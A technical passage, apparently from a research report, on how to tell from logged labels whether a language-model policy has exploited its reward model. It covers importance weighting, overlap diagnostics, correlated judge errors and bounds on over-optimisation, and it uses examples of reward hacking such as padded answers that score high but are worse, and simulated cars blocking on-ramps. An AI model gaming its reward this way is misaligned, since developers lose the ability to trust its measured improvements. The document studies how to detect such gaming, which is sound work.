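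The error reverses if the developer subtracts 2 from every reward, so that the best response earns 0 and the others earn −1. A policy that avoids every logged response then has an estimated value of 0, the same as the best possible policy. The average weight reveals the problem in both cases, because it should be close to 1 but is 100 in the first and 0 in the second. Swaminathan and Joachims found the same problem in a real dataset with 22 yes-or-no labels per item. When all losses were positive, learning from the ordinary weighted estimate produced a policy with an average weight of 0.000. That policy got 17.3 labels wrong per item on new data, compared with 3.4 for the logging policy. Using the self-normalised estimate brought the average weight to 0.94 and reduced the errors to 2.1 per item. The average weight is therefore worth checking, although the two-answer example passes that test.

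### The winner's curse over checkpoints

Even labels that trained neither model can give a misleading estimate if the developer uses them to choose a policy. Each policy's estimate is unbiased, but the highest one is likely to be high partly by luck (the winner's curse). Suppose training produces 20 checkpoints, all with the old policy's true value of 0.56, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate will average about 0.635. Estimates from the same log share part of their error, but even if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the highest estimate will average about 0.613.

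Saito and Nomura, in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even Be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*, state the problem as two inequalities. If $\hat c$ is the candidate with the highest estimate, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(\pi_{\hat c})\big] \;\ge\; \max_c V(\pi_c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi_{\hat c})\big].$$

The chosen candidate is the one with the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate. The best candidate's estimate is right on average, and the chosen candidate cannot be better than the best one. The chosen candidate's estimate is therefore too high on average, and the candidate may also be a poor choice.

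Their simulation shows how far a policy's estimated value can be from its true value. A search algorithm tried 1,000 settings for training a policy that chose among ten actions, and kept the one with the highest importance-weighted estimate on 1,000 validation records. When the logging policy chose at random, the search found a much better policy. When the logging policy was moderately good, the estimate rose greatly but the true value hardly changed. When it was nearly optimal, the search started from the logging policy and ended on a significantly worse one, although the estimate showed a substantial improvement. Results were similar with the doubly robust estimate.

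This is the same over-optimisation, but of the off-policy estimate instead of the reward model. In the nearly optimal case, random search reached a lower maximum estimate but found a better policy. Saito and Nomura then ranked candidates by a lower confidence bound and mixed each one with the logging policy whenever that policy seemed hard to improve on. In the nearly optimal case, the lower bound raised the final true value by 1.6% and mixing raised it by 23.6%, so most of the protection came from staying close to the logging policy.

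A developer who tries several estimators and reports the most favourable result makes the same mistake. In *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025) choose an estimator by how closely its result on one part of the log matches an unbiased estimate on the rest. They warn that a poor estimator can be chosen by chance when there are many candidates, so they penalise each estimator for how much its error varies across random splits. For checkpoints, the simplest remedy is to choose one with one set of labels and evaluate it with another, but a developer can also use bounds that hold for all candidates at once.

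### A second reward model as the judge

To avoid paying for labels, a developer may have a second reward model score the new policy's responses. This works to the extent that the two models make different errors. If their errors are unrelated, there is no reason to expect the second model to overrate the same responses as the first.

Each model's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a part of its own, $u_1$ or $u_2$. The difference between their scores is $u_1 - u_2$, so the shared part cancels. In the three-answer example, if the second model correctly scores the padded answer 0.2, its average score shows the full decline of 0.15. But if it scores the padded answer 0.6, its average rises from 0.58 to 0.65. The comparison then reveals only 0.165 of the 0.385 exploitation gap, and the developer still concludes that the policy has improved.

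In an early test of this kind, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, then used one to guide the policy and the other to measure it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that both models came from the same pretraining data (the general text a language model learns from first), so the test may have understated how much the policy exploited the reward model that guided it.

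To measure how much pretraining matters, researchers pretrained five models with different random seeds and trained five reward models from each. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, gave a single response an average score of 0.67. When one of these models picked the best of 64 responses, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave those picks an average of 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. The estimated overstatement was therefore 11% of the score gain when the judge came from the same run, and 24% when it came from another run. All 25 reward models learned from the same human preferences, so even the 24% estimate probably leaves out some shared error.

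An ensemble of reward models can also guide training. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They compared averaging the scores with two more cautious rules, which take the lowest score or subtract a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty.

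Disagreement within the ensemble could also serve as a warning. When a policy was trained on the average score, the variance between the five models nearly tripled. With wrong labels in the training data, it grew about 2.5 times, but by only about 20% when training penalised disagreement. Low disagreement is weaker evidence then, because the policy has been trained to produce it.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. With the largest models, averaging five reward models from different pretraining runs gave a 90% win rate over the starting policy, compared with 87.3% for five from the same run and 85.3% for a single model. But some forms of exploitation affected every reward model in an ensemble. About 8% of the preferred answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled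 in length. The usual evaluator was a larger model trained on the same preferences as the reward models. Evaluation with a separate language model that had not seen those preferences showed more over-optimisation, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

More judges do not remove a shared error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' own scores cannot identify it. If five judges all give padded answers 0.9, the answers may be worth 0.9, or they may be worth 0.2 and all five judges may overrate them by 0.7. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence. They also give a formula for how many independent judges a panel of $J$ is worth when its errors have an average correlation of $\rho$:

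$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten language-model judges, which makes them about as informative as 3.5 independent judges. The calculated limit for any number of judges with that correlation is 4.8 independent ones. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between systems, a difference looked significant only because the analysis ignored the judges' shared errors.

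Choosing stronger judges does not seem to make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, even from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another kind of automated judge. Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels, because every judge that answers correctly is then marked wrong. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the reference standard looks exactly like a shared error. A second reward model is therefore most informative when it contradicts the first, and its agreement is weak evidence that a policy has improved.

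### Labels to set aside before training

The check needs at least a set of logged responses with labels from the trusted standard itself, and the developer must not have used this set to train the reward model, train the policy or choose a checkpoint. The easiest way to get one is to withhold whole prompts before reward-model training, so that no prompt appears in both sets. This probably affects training only slightly. Withholding 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, by only about 0.6%, and this quantity tracked the best achievable gain in the experiments of Aouad and colleagues. If the developer returns to training after a poor result, the next policy needs a new set, because the old labels have influenced it.

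## The overlap conditions

Overlap is the extent to which the old policy wrote the kinds of response that the new policy favours. If there is too little overlap, labels on the old policy's responses may not be enough to measure the new policy, even if they were held out from training. The weakest overlap condition is that the old policy could have written every response that the new one writes. A stronger condition is that the importance weights have finite variance. Ultimately, the developer needs enough effective labels to measure a change of the size that matters.

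### Common support

Two policies have common support if the logging policy gives a positive probability to everything the target policy can write:

$$\pi(y|x) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_0(y|x) > 0.$$

If the new policy can produce responses that the old policy cannot, those responses will be missing from the old policy's logs, however long the logs are. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) show in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the importance-weighted estimate then omits exactly the reward the new policy earns on those responses.

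A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) with a softmax function, which turns any finite scores into positive probabilities. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so every response has a positive probability. But many systems truncate the distribution by sampling only from the 50 most likely tokens, or from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%, which gives all other tokens zero probability. If each token that the target policy generates has a 1% chance of falling outside the logging policy's set, the logging policy could have produced only $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%, of the target policy's 200-token responses. A developer who wants to reuse a log should therefore sample its responses without truncation, as Landesberg and Narayan did.

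A tiny positive probability under the old policy is little better than zero. If the log contains $n$ responses, a response with a weight above $n$ is more than $n$ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. The old policy's total probability of writing any such response is therefore below $1/n$, so the log contains fewer than one of them on average, even if the new policy writes them often. Without any labels, a developer can estimate how much of the new policy's behaviour the log probably lacks by sampling fresh responses from the new policy and computing the share with weights above $n$.

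### Variance and effective sample size

The weights average 1 under the logging policy, so their variance is the average squared weight minus 1. This is the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(w-1)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2] - 1.$$

If labels lie between 0 and 1, a squared weighted label is never larger than the squared weight. The standard error of the importance-weighted estimate is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)/n}$.

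The effective sample size expresses the same quantity as a number of labels. In a long log the weights sum to about $n$ and their squares to about $n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]$, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{n}{1+\chi^2}.$$

If the spread of the labels is unrelated to the weights, the self-normalised estimate is about as precise as a plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ labels. In the three-answer example, the mean squared weight is $0.01/0.70 + 0.09/0.25 + 0.36/0.05 \approx 7.57$, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is $1{,}000/7.57$, or about 132 labels, which is 13% of the log.

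Landesberg and Narayan list a finite mean squared weight among their assumptions. Common support already guarantees this for a language model with a maximum response length, because the number of possible responses is finite, but the variance can still be enormous. Landesberg and Narayan also estimate how quickly large weights become rare. If the chance of a weight above $t$ falls roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$ and this pattern continues indefinitely, an $\alpha$ below 2 implies an infinite variance. In a real log, an $\alpha$ below 2 is a sign that a few more records could change the estimate completely.

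How large the effective sample must be depends on the change the developer wants to detect. A two-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 standard errors. Labels between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so detecting a change of $\delta$ takes about

$$n_{\text{eff}} \ge \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.5}{\delta}\right)^2 = \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}.$$

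This ignores the error in the old policy's value, which the unweighted labels measure more precisely. Detecting the decline of 0.15 in the example requires 87 effective labels, so the log is long enough. Detecting a change of 0.02 would require 4,900, or about 37,000 logged labels at the same overlap. No fixed percentage therefore separates good overlap from bad.

### Why KL divergence is the wrong gauge

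Developers already monitor the KL divergence because training penalises it. It is the new policy's average log-weight, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log w]$. The new policy's average weight is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[w] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2] = 1+\chi^2$. An average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average, so

$$e^{\mathrm{KL}} \le 1 + \chi^2.$$

*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the gap between the two sides has no upper limit, because taking logarithms dampens the influence of rare, large weights. Overlap can therefore be poor even when the KL divergence is small, although a large KL divergence does prove that overlap is poor.

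Suppose that $\log w$ is normally distributed under $\pi_0$ with variance $s^2$. Its mean must be $-s^2/2$ for the weights to average 1. The KL divergence is then $s^2/2$, and the mean squared weight is $e^{s^2}$, or $e^{2\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about 22,000 at 5 nats. Best-of-$N$ sampling reaches the same KL divergence at $N \approx 402$, but its mean squared weight is only about 201. Its weights never exceed $N$.

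| At a KL divergence of 5 nats | Normal log-weights | Best-of-402 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared weight | 22,026 | 201 |
| Effective labels in a log of 100,000 | 4.5 | 497 |
| Largest possible weight | No limit | 402 |

No policy at 5 nats can have a mean squared weight below $e^5 \approx 148$, so best-of-402 is close to the ideal case.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove the well-known result that, in a fairly general setting, about $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate. At 5 nats that is 148 samples. But with normal log-weights, half of the new policy's responses have a weight above 148, so a log of 148 responses would miss roughly half of the new policy's behaviour. Reducing that share to 5% takes about 27,000 responses, which is close to the mean squared weight. The KL divergence therefore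 gives only a rough idea of the required sample size in this case. *Beyond exponential tilting* derives from the same result an error that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) reconciles the two measures. When the weights have finite variance, accuracy requires a sample size comparable to the chi-squared divergence. When the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is finite, the required sample size is comparable to $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the typical error can be moderate even though the mean squared error is infinite. A developer who wants a standard error needs to use the chi-squared divergence, but can treat $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ as a minimum sample size. For the policy that Wang and colleagues trained to a KL divergence of 112 nats, even this minimum exceeds $10^{48}$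 labels.

Such numbers arise because a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the tokens were independent, their mean squared weights would multiply too. Changing a 50–50 choice between two tokens to 57–43 gives a mean squared weight of roughly 1.02. At 1.02 per token, the product is about 52 over 200 tokens and 2,750 over 400, which reduces the effective sample size to 1.9% and 0.04% of the log, respectively.

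Landesberg and Narayan simulated this with exact weights and tokens drawn independently from a vocabulary of 1,000. For medium and large policy changes, the weighted estimate's error grew from about 0.02 to 0.5 as responses lengthened from 25 to 400 tokens. They conclude that no estimator can overcome this limit. However, the reward in their simulation depended only on the first token, so weighting by that token alone would have avoided the problem. With real text, a developer rarely knows which tokens matter, so the conclusion probably holds for most open-ended responses.

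### Probabilities, prompts and labels

Good overlap is useful only if the weights are right. To compute a weight, a developer runs a logged response through both models, multiplies the token probabilities from each, and takes the ratio of the two products. The calculation must use the sampling settings that produced the response. For example, if a token has a 10% probability at a temperature of 1 and only one alternative, sampling at 0.7 lowers its probability to about 4%.

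Small errors in log-probabilities add up over a response. If one model's log-probabilities are too high by 0.005 nats per token, the weight of a 200-token response is wrong by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Independent random errors of 0.08 nats per token would reduce the effective sample size of an exact copy of the logging policy to 28% of the log. Landesberg and Narayan measured a similar 26% for their clone. They attribute this to causes such as differences in tokenisation and variation between identical requests to the server. They recommend repeating each calculation and checking that the log-probabilities of the prompt and the response add up to that of the two together. They dropped 39 of 5,000 prompts with missing or invalid probabilities.

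When the logging probabilities are unknown, Sun, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, propose judging the log by the uncertainty of reward models trained on it. They train several models that each predict a distribution of rewards, and split the variance of the prediction $\hat R$ into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat R) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat R\mid\theta]\big)}_{\text{disagreement between models}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(\hat R\mid\theta)\big]}_{\text{noise in the rewards}}.$$

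Here $\theta$ stands for one model's parameters. More data can reduce the disagreement but not the noise, so high disagreement on the new policy's responses suggests that the log covers them poorly. Low disagreement is weaker evidence of good coverage, because the models may share an error.

The logged prompts must also match those the new policy will face, because the weights correct only for differences in responses. Suppose a policy gains 0.05 on factual questions and loses 0.15 on open-ended ones. If open-ended prompts make up 20% of the log but 60% of real use, the policy appears to gain 0.01 on average but actually loses 0.07. A developer who knows both shares can reweight the prompts as well.

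Finally, the labels must follow the developer's current standard. If the old labels are more or less generous by a constant amount, this does not affect comparisons between policies. But if new guidelines penalise padding and the old ones did not, reweighting cannot correct the mismatch. The choice of responses to label also matters. If annotators skipped long answers, the labelled part of the log may contain no padded answers even though the full log does.

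### A log that misses the new behaviour

Suppose now that the old policy writes the padded answer with probability 0.0005 instead of 0.05, and the plain answer with probability 0.7495. Its true value is then 0.575. The new policy is unchanged, with a value of 0.41, so training has made the responses worse by 0.165. The two policies still have common support, and the padded answer has a weight of 1,200. The probability that a log of 1,000 responses contains no padded answers is $0.9995^{1000}$, or about 61%.

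In such a log, the plain and good answers contribute $0.05 + 0.24 = 0.29$ to the new policy's value. The answers that make up the remaining 60% of the new policy's probability have no labels, and each estimate accounts for them differently.

| Estimate | Implied reward of a padded answer | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance-weighted | 0 | 0.29 |
| Self-normalised | 0.725, the weighted average of the other answers | 0.725 |
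| Doubly robust | 0.9, the reward model's score | 0.83 |
| True value | 0.2 | 0.41 |

The self-normalised estimate shows an improvement of 0.15 over the old policy. The doubly robust estimate returns the average score because its correction is zero. Only the importance-weighted estimate shows a decline, and that depends on where the reward scale starts. On a scale from −1 to 0, a missing answer would count as 0, the best possible score. Sachdeva and colleagues use such a scale to show that if a policy puts 60% of its probability on responses that the old policy never writes, its value can be estimated at −0.1 when it is really −0.7, even with unlimited data.

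Neither the effective sample size nor the KL divergence shows that this log is misleading. The effective sample size is about 43%, because the largest weight in the log is only 1.2. It is 13% in the original example, where the log does reveal the decline. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a default minimum of 30%, but anyone using that rule alone would reject the informative log and accept the misleading one. The KL divergence is 4.1 nats, and $e^{4.1}$ is about 61, far fewer than 1,000.

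Among the diagnostics that use only the log's weights, only the mean weight reveals the problem. It is about 0.4 instead of 1, and its standard error, computed from the same log, is 0.015, so the shortfall of 0.6 is far too large to be noise. The shortfall also matches the share of the new policy's probability that the log misses. Self-normalisation divides by the mean weight, so a developer who looks only at normalised weights will not see the shortfall.

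Fresh responses from the new policy show that the earlier effective sample size was too high. Their average weight estimates $1+\chi^2$, as shown above. Since 60% of them have a weight of 1,200, the average is about 720, and the effective sample size is about 0.14% of the log. With real text, even fresh responses may miss the largest weights, so this figure can still be too high.

A log of 1,000 responses has a 30% chance of containing exactly one padded answer. That answer raises the mean weight to 1.6, reduces the effective sample size to fewer than two responses, and lowers the doubly robust estimate from 0.83 to −0.01. The estimate averages 0.41 over many logs, as the theory predicts, but no single log of this size gives a result near that. The developer would need about 6,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing any padded answer, and about 105,000 to match the original example's standard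 error of 0.058.

### Clipping and smoothing the weights

*Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), a review, describes capping large weights, also called truncation or clipping, which replaces each weight $w$ with $\min(w,\tau)$ for some cap $\tau$. The square of a capped weight is at most $\tau w$, and $w$ averages 1, so the mean of the squared capped weights is at most $\tau$. With $n$ labels between 0 and 1, the standard error is then at most $\sqrt{\tau/n}$, however different the policies are. For example, with a cap of 3 and 1,000 labels, the standard error is below 0.055.

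The cost is bias. For weighted labels it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{\text{capped}}] - V(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{\tau}{w}\right)\ell\right].$$

In the original example, a cap of 3 removes three quarters of the padded answer's weight. This puts the estimate $0.6 \times 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0.09$ below the true value, at the 0.32 found earlier. In the doubly robust estimate, the weight multiplies the reward model's error instead of the label, so the same cap turned a decline into an apparent improvement.

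Some estimators replace the large weights with predictions. The Switch estimator uses weighted labels where the weights are at or below a threshold and the reward model's scores where they are above it. In the example, any threshold below 12 gives $0.05 + 0.24 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.83$, the same as the direct estimate. The choice of threshold matters a great deal. Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues point out in *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* that estimating the resulting bias is as hard as off-policy evaluation, because the bias depends on the unknown true value.

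Smoothing averages the weights of similar responses instead of cutting the largest. Landesberg and Narayan fit weights that rise or fall steadily with the judge's score, then mix the fits to minimise variance. Smoothing can make a decline look like a gain. Suppose it pools the good and padded answers because their scores, 0.8 and 0.9, are close. Both then have a weight of $0.9/0.3 = 3$. The mean weight stays at 1 and the effective sample size rises from 13% to 37%, so both diagnostics look fine. But the estimate from the weighted labels rises from 0.41 to 0.68, which changes a decline of 0.15 into an apparent gain of 0.12.

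Pooling is harmless when responses with similar scores have similar labels on average. Over-optimisation breaks this pattern by producing bad responses with high scores. In the Arena experiment, smoothing raised the effective sample size from below 1% to above 80% for policies that differed from the logging policy. But the weighted estimates still ranked policies no better than chance.

Neither capping nor smoothing the weights helps when the padded answers are missing from the log. A cap above 1.2 changes nothing, and there are no large weights for smoothing to average. Sachdeva and colleagues likewise point out that estimates fail for unsupported actions because of bias, which reducing the variance cannot fix.

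### The coverage-limited bound

Landesberg and Narayan derive a minimum standard error for weighted labels that depends on how often the old policy writes what the new one typically writes. Let $T$ be a set of responses, and let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the probabilities that the target policy and the logging policy write a response in it. The smallest variance of the label noise for any response in the set is $\sigma_T^2$. The bound is

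$$\mathrm{SE} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta}}\cdot\sqrt{1+\chi^2_T},$$

where $\chi^2_T$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies when both are restricted to $T$.

The proof counts only the variance from label noise. Even if the expected label of every response were known, this noise would contribute at least $\sigma_T^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2\mathbf{1}_T]$ to the variance of one weighted label, where $\mathbf{1}_T$ is 1 inside the set and 0 outside. The expectation equals $(\alpha^2/\beta)(1+\chi^2_T)$. Dividing this minimum contribution by $n$ and taking the square root gives the bound. The bound is zero if labels have no noise, so it is a minimum and not an estimate of the actual error.

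They choose $T$ by surprisal, the negative log-probability per token under the target policy. The set $T$ contains the 90% of the target policy's responses with the lowest surprisal, so $\alpha = 0.9$. Target-typicality coverage (TTC) is $\beta$, the share of logged responses that fall in $T$. They advise against relying on weighted logs when TTC is below 0.70, and in their Arena tests only the clone reached that threshold.

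If the three answers in the example are equally long, the typical set contains the good and padded answers. TTC is then 0.30 in the original version and about 0.25 in the version where padding is rare. The rule rejects both, although the decline is clear in the first log. Landesberg and Narayan set the threshold for about 5,000 prompts and differences near 0.02. Detecting a decline of 0.15, which is 7.5 times as large, takes about one fifty-sixth as many effective labels.

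TTC also barely distinguishes the two versions, while the full bound is about ten times larger in the version with rare padding. With yes-or-no labels, both typical answers have a noise variance of 0.16. For 1,000 labels, the bound is 0.035 in the original version, not far below the actual standard error of 0.040. In the version with rare padding it is 0.34, which makes a decline of 0.165 undetectable. The coverage factor $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ rises only from 1.6 to 1.8. Nearly all the difference comes from the mismatch inside the typical set, which raises the factor $\sqrt{1+\chi^2_T}$ from 1.7 to 14.9. This mismatch is larger with rare padding because the old policy writes good answers often and padded ones almost never.

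A developer should therefore compute the full bound for the change that matters instead of applying the 0.70 rule. The quantity $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2\mathbf{1}_T]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_\pi[w\mathbf{1}_T]$, so the developer can estimate it from fresh responses sampled from $\pi$, without new labels. Estimating it from the log would repeat the earlier mistake, because a log without padded answers also lacks their weights.

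### What can be concluded without overlap

When the log does not cover part of the new policy's behaviour, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into the part the log covers and the part it does not. They estimate the first by weighting and bound the second.

The simplest limits come from the reward scale. In the log without padded answers, the covered part contributes 0.29 to the new policy's value, and the other 60% of responses could have any average reward from 0 to 1. The new policy's value is therefore between 0.29 and $0.29 + 0.6 = 0.89$, apart from sampling error. The old policy's value of 0.575 lies inside this range, so we cannot tell from the log whether the new policy is better. It is better only if the average reward for padded answers is above $(0.575-0.29)/0.6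 = 0.475$.

Khan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that similar cases have similar expected rewards. If rewards can differ by at most $L$ times the distance $d$ between two cases, each covered case $j$ with estimated reward $\hat\mu_j$ limits the reward $\mu_i$ of an uncovered case $i$:

$$\max_j\big(\hat\mu_j - L\,d_{ij}\big) \;\le\; \mu_i \;\le\; \min_j\big(\hat\mu_j + L\,d_{ij}\big).$$

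In two partly simulated tests, the method's ranges contained the true value and were narrower than those from the reward scale alone. The method measures distance between the situations in which a policy acts. For language models, a natural extension would be to measure distance between numerical representations of whole prompts and responses.

The extension is risky when a policy has exploited its reward model. Suppose a padded answer looks much like a good one worth 0.8, and the developer assumes their rewards differ by at most 0.3. This assumption implies that padded answers are worth at least 0.5, which puts the new policy's value between 0.59 and 0.89. This whole range is above the old policy's value, but the new policy's true value is 0.41. Allowing a difference of 0.6 would lower the bottom of the range to 0.41, and the range would no longer show a false improvement. Khan and colleagues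 recommend trying several values of $L$. A developer who does so should be wary of any improvement that disappears under a slightly weaker assumption.

Another option, which Sachdeva and colleagues consider, is to change the new policy by forbidding every action that the old policy cannot take and rescaling the remaining probabilities. In the example, the restricted policy would write 25% plain and 75% good answers, and its true value would be 0.725. The self-normalised estimate is therefore correct for the restricted policy, which never pads. A developer could deploy such a policy by discarding responses that are too unlikely under the old policy, but this would require running the old model on every response. It would also discard new responses that are better than anything in the log.

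In experiments on learning from logs, Sachdeva and colleagues found it particularly effective to consider only policies that rarely take unsupported actions. They measure how often a policy does so with the support divergence, the average probability that it takes an action the old policy cannot take. The mean weight converges to 1 minus the support divergence, so the developer can estimate the divergence by subtracting the mean weight from 1.

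New labels can also be limited to actions the log doesn't support. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) tries out only those actions and uses the log for the rest. In the example, 50 yes-or-no labels on fresh padded answers would estimate their value of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.057. Combined with the 0.29 from the log, this gives 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.037, enough to show that the new policy is worse than the old one.

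## Whether loss of overlap is a sign of exploitation

If the log does not cover the new policy's responses, we cannot use the old labels to measure its value, but the loss of overlap might itself be a sign of exploitation. Reward models tend to make their largest errors on kinds of response that were rare in their training data, and training against a reward model makes the responses it overrates more likely. A policy that exploits its reward model should therefore produce responses that the old policy rarely produced, so a collapse in the effective sample size would be evidence of exploitation.

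*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator. A few self-driving cars shared the road with human drivers and received a reward for the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary traffic, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers very rarely stop on an on-ramp and stay there, so a log of human driving would contain almost no examples of this behaviour.

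### How much overlap an overrating costs

Part of the argument is a theorem. The average amount by which the reward model overrates the new policy's responses is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$, where $e$ is score minus expected label. Importance weights turn this into an average over the old policy's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits it, because the average of a product is never larger than the product of the two root mean squares:

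$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w\,e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}.$$

A reward model that is accurate on the old policy's responses can therefore overrate the new policy badly only if the weights are large. Since the effective sample size is about $n/\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2]$, the inequality also limits how many labels still count. For an average overrating of 0.5 and a log of 10,000 labels, the limits are:

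| Root mean squared error on the log | Smallest possible mean squared weight | Largest possible effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 1,600 (16%) |
| 0.1 | 25 | 400 (4%) |
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 (1%) |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 4 (0.04%) |

Exploitation that reduces the effective sample to 4% of the log can still be clearly detectable from that log. Suppose the reward model scores 96% of the old policy's responses correctly and overrates the other 4% by 0.5, which makes its root mean squared error 0.1. If the new policy writes only the overrated kind, those responses have an importance weight of 25, and the log contains about 400 of them. Even with yes-or-no labels, the doubly robust correction then has a standard error of at most 0.035, so an overrating of 0.5 is at least 14 standard errors from zero.

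The last row of the table is much less favourable. A reward model with an error of only 0.01 on the log is hard to exploit, but a policy that exploits it by 0.5 leaves at most four effective labels. The log therefore provides less information about a given amount of exploitation when the reward model fits the log better.

The three-answer example comes close to these limits. Its root mean squared error is 0.157 and the overrating is 0.42, so the mean squared weight must be at least 7.2, and it is 7.57. In the version where the old policy almost never pads, the minimum and the actual value are both about 720.

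The inequality is most useful for ruling out severe exploitation. If the effective sample size estimated from fresh responses is 50% and the error on the logged data is 0.1, the average overrating cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}\times 0.1 \approx 0.14$.

Noisy labels make the error on the log look larger than it is. With yes-or-no labels in the three-answer example, the root mean squared difference between label and score is 0.50, although the reward model's error is 0.157. Using 0.50 in the inequality gives a limit of about 1.4, which is more than the full reward scale. A developer can remove the effect of the noise by collecting two independent labels for some of the logged responses and multiplying each label's difference from the score by the other's. These products average to the squared error, because the noise in the two labels is independent and cancels on average.

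### Why a small error on the log is not enough

The inequality is an upper limit, so the real damage could in principle always be much smaller. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that it can be nearly as large. They study methods that choose responses using only an imperfect reward model and samples from a base policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root mean squared error on the base policy's responses, and let $C$ be the mean squared weight of a better policy that the method is trying to match. For any such method and any achievable $C$ of at least 16, there is a case in which the method falls short of the better policy by at least

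$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the worst case, an error of 0.1 and a mean squared weight of 25 give a shortfall of at least 0.125. A developer who tests a reward model only on the old policy's responses therefore cannot rule out a shortfall of this size after optimisation, even if the average error on those responses is low.

Squared error has a weakness as a measure of reward-model quality. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes the squared error but not which response best-of-$N$ picks. Two reward models that lead to the same choices can therefore have very different limits based on squared error.

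Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this problem by using a correlation. They call a score a correlated proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the old policy's behaviour. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true value than the old policy, which means the exploitation gap exceeds the score gain.

Their main theorem applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to rewards in standard units. Let $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_V$ be the standard deviations of scores and true rewards over the old policy's responses. Subtract $\rho$ times the standardised true reward from the standardised score. The difference averages zero under the old policy and has a variance of $1-\rho^2$, so its average under the new policy is at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives

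$$\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{S(\pi)-S(\pi_0)}{\sigma_S} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}\right).$$

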